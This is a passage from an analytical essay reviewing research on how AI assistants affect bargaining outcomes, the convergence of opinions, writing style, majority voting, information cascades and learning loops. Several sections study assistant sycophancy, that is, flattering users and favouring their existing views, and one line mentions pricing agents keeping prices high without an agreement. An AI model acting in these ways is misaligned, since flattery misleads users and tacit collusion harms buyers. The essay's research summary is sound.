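Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, especially since real users wouldn't see the results they could have had with another assistant, but the evidence is weak. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference. The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues.

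Instructions made less difference than the model did. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. An ordinary user might not be able to make up for a weaker assistant by telling it to bargain harder.

An earlier simulation suggests that the harm depends on which side has the weaker assistant. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. If this pattern held generally, a weak assistant would cost a small business more than it would cost a shopper. But the averages mostly reflect home sales, since the typical payment was over $1.4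 million.

Weak assistants also made worse mistakes. One of the smallest models agreed to pay more than its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the strong model. No assistant did so when the budget covered the full retail price, so the risk fell on users with less to spend. Developers can catch this overspending by testing an assistant on its own, but not its bargaining disadvantage, which depends on its opponent.

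More capable models don't always use their advantage to take more of the gains. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, the most capable model in one comparison, made more balanced deals as a buyer, leaving more of the gains to the seller. A firm might not want this, though, and could train or choose a tougher negotiator.

These experiments support Kulveit's claim that better representation can bring better deals, but the differences were moderate and not universal. None of them tested a large firm with vastly more computing power against ordinary people, or a firm's many coordinated agents against citizens' separate ones. In the pricing experiments, two or three sellers could keep prices high without an agreement, but five couldn't. If group size matters as much for citizens, thousands of separate assistants will need an explicit way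 to act together.

### When a worse price also weakens self-government

Someone who pays $2.45 too much for a used book loses money, but her town can still decide what it wants and act on it. Even a large market loss leaves self-government intact if the public can find out about it and change the rules that caused it.

Suppose a developer wants to buy 30 plots beside the forest, and its assistant out-bargains the landowners' assistants by $2,000 a plot. The landowners lose $60,000 in total, but they can still object to the building plan, and the town still decides whether to approve it.

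Now suppose each contract also offers the landowner $500 for a promise not to object. Her assistant explains the clause accurately, and she accepts because one more objection probably won't change the result. If all 30 landowners reason this way, the planning office hears nothing from the people who know the land best. Each has made a free and informed choice, but the rest of the town has lost information it needed, and nobody has paid the town for that loss. Better bargaining might get the landowners more than $500, but it wouldn't make the office any better informed. A rule that made such promises unenforceable would protect the town however capable the assistants were.

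Money can also turn into political power. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 residents spends $20,000 a year on things their assistants bargain for, and weaker assistants cost them 2% of it. That moves $400,000 a year from residents to sellers. The money may have no political effect if it is spread among many competing shops, but if it goes to one firm that pays for local campaigns, it could help that firm shape the rules under which residents bargain. Laws on political spending can limit that influence even if the prices stay unfair.

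Voters are unlikely to demand a remedy for overpayment that nobody notices. In *Project Deal*, the clearest evidence came from comparing hundreds of transactions, which no single participant could have done. A competition authority could make the same comparison if it had the records, but so far it would struggle to get them. None of the studies of multi-agent trading covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded coordination between different firms in a live market.

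In the freight simulation, the platform decided whether shippers could see how much capacity was left. If a real platform earned more from congestion, it would have a reason to hide that information. Shippers who could get a regulator to require disclosure would still have a say in how their market works, whichever assistants they used.

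## Whether assistants make people's choices, language and opinions more alike

In the freight market, assistants made the choices themselves, and many made the same one. When people ask an assistant for advice but decide for themselves, it could make their decisions either more or less varied. A few similar models, each with its usual arguments and phrases, might reduce the variety of choices, opinions or language across a population, which researchers call homogenization.

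The opposite prediction is based on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users and favour what they already think. If Ana leans towards saving the forest and Ben leans towards building, each hears mostly reasons for their own view, and they end up further apart.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an assistant can make even a rational person surer of their theory without saying anything false, by picking only examples that fit it. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, and those helped by an ordinary GPT model became slightly more confident between the first and third rounds. But this doesn't show whether people who start with opposite views end up closer together or further apart.

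### A test with 30 kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured that distance directly. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money, and how much tax someone owes. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk first for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or to do the same with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

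The table shows the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices normally vary.

| | Considerations that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version left the gap about the same as with no chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the changes were too small to rule out chance. Only one task, which measured how much people would pay for coffee, showed a widening that came close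 to statistical significance.

Few experts predicted this result. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made that answer more likely.

Overall variety fell by less than the gap did. If half the participants lean each way and people within each group differ as much as before, the total variance of their choices falls by about 10%.

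### Why flattery didn't drive people apart

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people look for information in the chatbot's advice and discount the flattery they expect. In their model, the assistant has one honest estimate of the best choice, and shifts it by an amount β towards whatever each user already favours. Users subtract the shift they expect, β̄, and give what remains a weight w. If their views start a distance G apart, the gap changes by

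w[2(β − β̄) − G].

Suppose Ana's view is at +1 and Ben's is at −1, so G is 2, and each gives the assistant a weight of 0.25.

| Flattery β | Expected flattery β̄ | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Flattery has no effect on the gap when users expect the right amount of it. Unexpected flattery weakens the convergence, as the more sycophantic chatbot did. Naivety also weakens it, and participants who used AI less than weekly did converge less. People also converged more in conversations with more facts and opposing arguments. Both patterns fit the account, but they are correlations, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

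The last row matters most for assistants that respect autonomy. Such an assistant shouldn't slant its arguments to please the user, and a developer can test for that slant one user at a time. But removing the slant would make users more alike, at least until they stopped expecting it.

Companies don't seem to be making their models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but none as strongly as the more sycophantic chatbot, and there was no upward trend after 2024. Participants also found that chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated potentially distorting conversations more highly, but they had brought their own concerns, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were solving problems set by researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept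 that flattery could have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity.

### Agreeing on the right answer or on the assistant's habit

People can converge because they have learned something true or because they have picked up the assistant's habits. In the model, the gap between the two users shrinks by the same amount in either case, because both move towards the assistant's estimate even if it is wrong.

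Suppose the true answer is 0, but the assistant's honest estimate is 0.8. After correctly discounting the flattery, Ana moves from 1 to 0.95 and Ben from −1 to −0.55. Both are closer to the truth, but their average, which was exactly right before, is now off by 0.2. A test of how well the assistant informs each user would show two improvements, even though the town's decision gets worse if it acts on the average view.

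The experiment can only partly separate the two kinds of convergence. Seven of the 30 tasks count as objective, and improved accuracy on those tasks is good evidence that people learned something. However, accuracy here means how close each person was to the right answer. Individuals can get closer to it while the group's average moves further away, as happened with Ana and Ben.

The remaining tasks are harder to interpret. In one, participants were asked whether they would support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Two people's answers may become more alike because each learns of a consideration they had overlooked, or because the chatbot tends to weigh income against inflation in the same way. Participants became more confident in their subjective choices too, but either process could cause that.

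A stronger test would record what the chatbot recommends when it has no information about the user, then check whether both groups move towards that recommendation. It would also include assistants that tend to give different answers. This study used two models, both from OpenAI, and both narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Political opinions

Most of the evidence on politics comes from studies of chatbots told to take a side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which US Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot posing as a partisan. When the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with people on its own side or agreeing with people on the other, participants felt less hostile towards the other party and thought the two sides were closer together. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated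 Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than two other kinds of chatbot did.

Ordinary assistants may have less effect. In a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not change attitudes on four highly polarised issues, though versions built to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. The effect on political disagreement therefore seems to depend heavily on how a company instructs its assistant.

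### Writing in the same style

Most questions of style have no right answer, but people may still have reasons to write like the assistant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each have a preferred style and share an assistant with a style of its own. Each writer chooses a level of conformity, λ, from 0 (keeping her style) to 1 (adopting the assistant's). Her choice depends on three things:

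- b, the benefit of clear, polished text close to the assistant's style
- c, the cost of giving up her own style
- θ, the value she places on sounding different from other writers.

Moving slightly closer to the assistant's style brings her a gain proportional to (b − θ)(1 − λ) and a cost proportional to cλ. If b is greater than θ, she stops where the two are equal, at

λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c).

With b = 2, θ = 0.5 and c = 1, she chooses 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

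Ana's choice also affects other writers, because as her writing becomes more like the assistant's, Ben's stands out from it less. If other writers also value distinctiveness at 0.5, subtracting another 0.5 from the benefit gives the level that is best for everyone, 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. But each writer does best at 0.6 whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to stop at 0.5.

The next table covers hypothetical writers whose styles each start at a distance of 1 from the assistant's and differ from it in unrelated ways. Variety is the average squared difference between writers' styles, as a share of its starting value.

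| Conformity | Variety | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody conforms) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 (best for all) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 (equilibrium) | 0.16 | −0.26 |

The best outcome has about 1.56 times as much variety as the equilibrium, a ratio that Thejaswi and colleagues call the "price of monoculture". The writers lose little, since the equilibrium still gives them 96% of the possible gain from conforming. Most of the fall in variety would happen even in the best outcome.

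Other values give very different results. If nobody cares about standing out, conformity harms no one. If b is only 0.8, each writer still conforms a little, although everyone would be best off if nobody did. If writers value standing out far more than keeping their own style, the price of monoculture can grow without limit.

These formulas leave out readers, who may prefer a common style. An official with thousands of letters to read probably does. If readers' benefit takes the same form as b and adds 0.5 to it, the best level in the example rises to 0.6, and the writers no longer conform too much. Some writers may also be glad to lose distinctive features of their writing, such as traces of their first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting academic abstracts with a language model weakened those traces. It calls the result an upper bound, because few researchers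 have a model rewrite everything.

In a model by Thejaswi and colleagues, personalization can preserve some variety in writing style. When writers share an assistant and conformity is 0.6, the differences between them shrink to 40% of their original size. If each writer has her own assistant, which draws two-thirds of its training text from her writing and the rest from everyone's, the differences shrink only to 67%. Retraining a shared assistant on its users' text changes the common style but doesn't restore the differences. The researchers haven't fitted the model to real writers, and it covers only style, not ideas.

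### When the argument changes too

An assistant can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an assistant. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the control group, which had no assistant. Essays by people who had access to the assistant but used it lightly or not at all resembled the control group's.

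The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants decided how much to use it. People without a strong view may have been more willing to let it write the essay, so the comparison can't show how much of the neutrality came from the assistant. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing students' edits with those of AI models. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three models to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, often towards supporting self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion when told only to correct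 the grammar.

The edited essays shifted in a common direction and were also less diverse. These are separate problems, because if every essay had moved equally far towards support, they would have differed from one another as much as before, but a reader would have misjudged where the writers stood. The town office could face both problems if residents sent edited letters without checking them. An edit that changes a resident's conclusion also fails her individually, so a per-user test can catch it.

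However, language models may not usually change the content of what people write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which language models made the writing more uniform but kept the core content. The paper also cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

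### How similar different models are

People could avoid a common style by using different assistants, if those assistants differ enough. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the highest score. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

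Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, a level that had seemed to indicate strong convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

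Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. In their own sample, 80% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have used that image since antiquity and might often choose it too. Asking for startling imagery made the models' answers more varied by several measures, though it didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

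*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 models' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages with answers that volunteers had already given to the same prompts.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Switching models therefore recovers about half of the variety lost when one model replaces different people. Different models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting them all to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in variety between one model's answers and people's. The study tested only models that anyone can download, so the figures may differ for the most widely used assistants.

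### Why the amount depends on the baseline

All these measurements compare observed similarity with an expected amount. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) use tests with right and wrong answers to show how much the result can depend on the expected amount chosen.

Two models can be both right or both wrong more often than their overall accuracy would predict simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 70% of questions correctly. If their successes are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so their results match on 58%. If their results actually match on 70%, differences in difficulty could explain the extra 12 percentage points. For example, if half the questions are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 45% success rate, the results of two models that are independent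 within each group would match on 70.5% of questions.

Jo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed results from 72 models on about 14,000 questions. Once they allowed for how hard the questions were, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

However, researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model in a study shares a weakness, the questions they all miss because of it look hard. When Jo and colleagues studied OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost independent, and the correlation between them appeared only after other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, checking several, and investigating why the results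 differ.

The right baseline depends on what people want to know. Adjusting for question difficulty makes sense when testing whether shared training made the models alike, but it can mislead a town that relies on them. If every assistant gets a hard question about the water supply wrong, residents receive the same false answer whether the cause is difficulty or shared training. The town needs to know how often its residents would have made the same mistake without assistants.

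## What shared advice does to majority votes and to learning from others

A town can reach the right answer by majority vote even when many of its residents are wrong, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that knowing whether one of them is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as more people vote.

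Independence is the hard condition to meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot doesn't provide it. Two residents who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report, in which case both are likely to be wrong. An assistant that many residents consult is another shared source.

### One adviser for 101 voters

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether clearing the forest would harm the town's water supply. If each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each resident is now right more often, but because all 101 votes follow the same advice, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

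The loss begins well before everyone follows the assistant.

| Residents who follow the assistant | Average resident is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

In the row with 20 followers, the majority is almost always right when the assistant is right. When the assistant is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 81 residents are, which happens about a third of the time. The majority's overall chance of being right is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 87%. In every row, a test of how the assistant affects its own users would show a gain of 20 percentage points for each follower.

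In a very large electorate, the change is more abrupt. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, reviews models in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability π and otherwise votes independently. If independent voters are right with probability p and the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − π)p. That is more than half only if

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

With p = 0.6, the limit is one in six. Among a million voters, if 15% follow the assistant, the majority loses almost no reliability, because 51% still vote correctly when the assistant is wrong. If 18% follow it, only 49.2% vote correctly when it is wrong, so the majority is no more reliable than the assistant.

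Karge also expresses this limit as a correlation between votes. If the leader is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². A limit of one in six then means a correlation of 1/36, or less than 0.03, which researchers could easily overlook.

### When the adviser makes up for the loss

The 98% baseline is generous because people had shared sources long before they had assistants. If all 101 residents used to rely on one newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the assistant raises the majority's chance of being right from 70% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and rejects the idea that huge electorates are close to infallible, because the evidence on some questions misleads almost everyone.

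The comparison also depends on how accurate the voters are. If each of 101 independent voters is right 52% of the time, the majority is right only about 66% of the time, so they would do better to follow the assistant. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. An assistant that is right more than 98% of the time is more accurate than even the independent majority in the original example.

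A shared source doesn't have to make people's mistakes coincide, either. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that common influences don't easily rule independence in or out. Suppose the assistant gives no verdict on the water supply but helps each resident check her own evidence, raising her accuracy from 60% to 65% while her mistakes stay independent. The majority would then be right 99.9% of the time. This would help each resident less than a verdict that raised her accuracy to 80%, but it would help the town far more.

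### Voters who weigh the advice

In the example, if residents only want their own votes to be right, weighing the assistant's answer against what they already know should lead them to the same votes as copying it. Each resident's own information gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of her view, while the assistant's answer gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its own, so she should side with the assistant whenever they conflict.

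The town as a whole would do best to treat the assistant's answer as three or four extra votes. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use to add up evidence, the answer counts for as much as ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 3.4, residents' opinions. But when everyone follows the assistant, its answer determines all 101 votes. A resident with unusually good information, such as a hydrologist, may still have reason to overrule it.

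Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, study voters who care only about whether the group gets the right answer and who all hear the same expert. They show that if the expert is more accurate than each voter, always voting on one's own information is not an equilibrium. A vote matters only if the others are evenly split. Their votes then cancel out, so the voter should trust the expert over her own information. Everyone following the expert is an equilibrium, because no single vote can then change the result.

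If the expert isn't too accurate, there is also a better equilibrium, in which voters who disagree with the expert usually vote for their own view but occasionally switch. In the example with 101 residents, they would vote for their own view about 98% of the time, and the majority would do very slightly better than with no assistant. Shared advice therefore doesn't have to damage a majority vote if voters know how to use it.

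In a laboratory experiment, Kawamura and Vlaseros had groups of 7 or 15 people guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a private signal that was right 65% of the time, and in some groups everyone also saw an expert signal that was right 70% of the time. In the better equilibrium, people whose private signal conflicted with the expert signal would have followed their own at least 94% of the time. They did so 35% of the time in the smaller groups and 31% in the larger ones.

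Groups of 15 with an expert made the same choice as the expert every time and were right in 70.0% of rounds, compared with 82.8% for groups of 15 without one. In groups of seven, the expert made no significant difference. Behaviour hardly changed over 60 rounds, although participants saw the result and the vote count after each one.

Many participants underestimated how much a group knows. In a questionnaire given to 45 people from the larger expert groups, 60% would rather have relied on the expert alone than on a majority of 15 private signals, which would have been right 89% of the time. Those who understood the majority's advantage followed their own signals more often, but they were too few to change the outcome. When the researchers mentioned the expert information once at the start instead of showing it every round, people followed their own signals 60% of the time, but the majority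 still agreed with the expert in 92% of rounds.

The participants couldn't talk to one another, and their private signals were all equally accurate. In a public debate, residents could learn that many of their neighbours doubt the assistant for separate reasons. These groups had no way to find that out.

### More than one adviser

If the 101 residents split about evenly among five assistants, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. This recovers most of the loss, but real models' errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between openly available models from different families. For models that are right 80% of the time, it calculates that even an infinitely large committee would have 21% to 90% of a single model's error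 rate, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The committee would be right about 82% to 96% of the time.

A resident could also consult several assistants herself, but their answers may be hard to interpret. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would split, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the user still sees a split about 61% of the time. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are 14 advisers.

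Someone who takes disagreement as a sign that the advice is worthless would therefore often ignore a good majority. Agreement can mislead her too. If five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time all agree, they are wrong in about one in a thousand cases. Sasahara and colleagues point out that advisers who tend to make the same mistakes can be unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers would be. The user can't tell from the answers whether this is happening.

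### Learning from what others decide

People also learn from one another's choices, for example when they read earlier comments on a plan before posting their own. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how this can go wrong even if everyone reasons well. In their standard model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has some private information and sees all the earlier choices, but not the reasons for them. An information cascade occurs when successive people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own information.

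Suppose each resident's private signal is right 70% of the time, and anyone who is undecided follows her own signal.

1. The first resident has only her own signal, so she follows it.
2. The second can infer the first resident's signal from her choice. If his own signal disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and he follows his own.
3. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third resident starts afresh.
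4. If they chose the same way, the third resident has two signals on one side and at most one on the other. She copies them whatever her own signal is.
5. Her choice reveals nothing new, so the fourth resident is in the same position, and so is everyone after that.

The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they differ, the process repeats with the next pair. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. A thousand matching comments may contain no more information than the first two. If 101 residents had instead voted on their own signals, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

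One strong piece of evidence can end a cascade. If a resident has tested the water herself, she has reason to go against the crowd, and people who know she tested it will reconsider. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, note that if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, only a finite number of people choose wrongly. But very strong signals may be so rare that the expected number of mistakes is infinite.

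They then ask whether a planner could speed up learning by controlling what each person hears about earlier choices. For a broad class of signals, they prove that if learning is inefficient when people see all earlier choices, no disclosure policy alone can make it efficient. Precise information about others' choices helps the person who receives it choose well, but it also leads her to ignore her own signal, so her choice teaches the next person less. An assistant that accurately summarises what everyone else thinks would face the same conflict between serving its user and serving those who learn from her.

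### A cascade that starts with the AI

In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues add a shared AI signal to this model. Their example is a social media site that attaches an AI's verdict to each news story. Every user sees the verdict, forms her own impression, reads earlier users' judgments and adds hers. The verdict enters the process only once, at the start, but influences every user.

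If users trust the AI at least as much as their own impressions, the first user repeats its verdict. Her judgment reveals nothing about her own impression, so the second user repeats the verdict too, and no one's impression becomes public. If users trust the AI less, early users' judgments can still reveal their impressions. When each impression is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the truth at these rates.

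| How users treat the AI's verdict | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They trust it less than their own impression | 88.6% | 62.0% |
| They trust it at least as much | 100% | 0% |

An AI that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any single user, so each user gains by trusting it. If everyone trusts it, the crowd is also right 80% of the time, compared with 84% in the cascade model without AI. Lu and colleagues calculate that the AI has to be right about 84.5% of the time before the crowd does better by following it than by treating it as weak evidence.

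Even a weak AI signal that users treat with suitable caution can make the crowd less accurate. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the crowd is right 78% of the time, because one user who agrees with the AI is enough to start a cascade. Without the AI, it takes two. This comparison depends heavily on what undecided people do. If they copied the previous person instead of following their own signal, the crowd would be right only 70% of the time without AI, and both of these AI signals would help.

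Lu and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment, in which people judged news stories in 480 sequences of 11 participants. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions about 51.5% of the time, so perfectly calibrated users would all have followed the AI, but not all participants did. When people recorded their own impression first, they gave the AI about half as much weight as that impression, though about 3.5 times as much as one earlier participant's judgment. About 20% of participants trusted the AI at least as much as themselves. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its verdict were right well under 50% of the time, while groups without AI were right around 54% of the time.

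The news readers would have been right more often if they had trusted the AI more, whereas the committee members trusted the expert more than was good for the group. One likely reason is that committee members were told the exact accuracy of each signal, while news readers had to judge it for themselves. If so, an assistant that reports its accuracy honestly and convincingly could make its users right more often but also make cascades more common.

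Cascades can also mislead anyone who counts opinions. An official who sees 500 users agree may think they made 500 separate judgments when they all repeated one verdict. A site could reduce this error by showing which judgments people made before they saw the AI's advice.

Lu and colleagues also simulated giving each user an independent AI verdict. In a mixed crowd, where 40% of users trusted the AI too much, this raised accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. The gain would be smaller with real models, which share many errors. Calling in an expert when a cascade was slow to form also helped, because a wrong verdict usually meets more resistance. But it helped much less when users who trusted the AI too much started a cascade immediately.

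### When the AI learns from the people it advises

So far the AI's accuracy has been fixed. In practice, developers train new models partly on what people write, and people write partly what earlier models told them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop. In their model, each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly moves towards the average belief of the people she listens to. An AI also averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Its output changes by the rule

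new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A low ρ means fast updating. The weights represent how much of the training data comes from each group. The "learning gap" is the distance between the belief everyone eventually shares and the average of all the information people started with.

Suppose two-thirds of the town's residents live in the centre and one-third near the forest, and people are four times as likely to be connected to someone from their own area as to someone from the other. Everyone starts with equally good information, so the centre should have two-thirds of the influence on what the town ends up believing. Without an AI, it has 75%, because people near the forest hear more from people in the centre than the reverse. The next table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' formula to show the centre's influence with an AI.

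| Share of training data from the centre, and reliance on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds; both areas give the AI 20% weight | 72% | 69% |
| Two-thirds; the centre gives it 5%, the forest side 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 90%; both areas give the AI 20% weight | 80% | 86% |

In the second row, the training data represent the town fairly, but the fast AI still worsens the imbalance. It tracks current beliefs, which the centre already dominates, and passes them on mainly to people near the forest. The slow AI preserves more of what people originally knew.

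The main theorem generalises this. Developers can't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask which training weights would reduce the learning gap across a range of cases. They prove that ρ has a threshold. If the AI updates faster than the threshold allows, essentially no choice of weights works in every case, but if it updates more slowly, some range of weights does.

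Slow updating isn't enough by itself, as the last row shows. It makes the choice of training data matter more, so a slow AI trained mostly on the centre does more harm than a fast one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the larger group is twice the size of the smaller one and supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes learning worse. Giving the smaller group extra weight doesn't reliably fix this. When people don't rely much on the AI, the extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation and overcorrects when the groups mix freely.

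### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose people near the forest have firsthand knowledge of the water supply, and people in the centre have firsthand knowledge of traffic. Each topic has a local system that learns only from the people who know that topic, and those people rely on the system more than others do. These local systems reduce the learning gap on every topic, however fast they update. A single global system uses the same training weights for every topic. Weights that favour the forest side improve what the town learns about water but worsen what it learns about traffic. Replacing the local systems with a global one therefore worsens learning on at least one topic.

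Acemoglu and colleagues count newspapers, professional bodies and local associations as local systems, as well as AIs, so the result also applies to a town whose residents stop reading the local paper and ask a general assistant instead.

This result depends on how the model defines "global", however. The local systems are set up in advance to learn from the right people on each topic, while the global one has to treat every topic alike. A real assistant might learn to rely on forest residents about water and commuters about traffic, which would remove much of this disadvantage. Acemoglu and colleagues leave hybrids of global and local systems, and competition between several global ones, to future work. Their model also takes people's initial information as given, so it omits the possibility that people learn less on their own when an assistant can tell them the answer.

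### Whether errors can grow without limit

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether the same kind of loop could make errors grow indefinitely. In their model, errors spread between people, who forget or correct a share δ of them each period. People get a share μ of their information from AI, and the AI retrains on society's average level of error. Let α be how much human networks amplify errors by repeating them, and κ the share of AI errors that a regulator filters out. Errors die away if

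(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

By Bos and Bosi's formula, a society that would be stable without AI needs no filtering, however much people use AI. Without AI, society is stable if α(1 − δ) is below 1. In that case the left-hand side is always below 1 with AI too, even with no filtering. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that more use of AI requires more filtering in such a society.

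In this model, filtering matters only when people would amplify errors without limit on their own. In that case, more AI use reduces the need for filtering, because AI replaces gossip that would have magnified errors. If δ is 0.1 and α is 1.2, the regulator has to filter out 69% of AI errors when people get 10% of their information from AI, 24% when they get 20%, and none when they get half.

That reassurance also depends on the AI in this version having no source of error except its training data. If it has a constant bias of its own as well, even a stable society settles at a permanent level of error. Bos and Bosi also show that errors fade more slowly in a society divided into separate groups, and that filtering helps more when it targets the few accounts or platforms with the most influence.

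### Elections, where voters also differ in values

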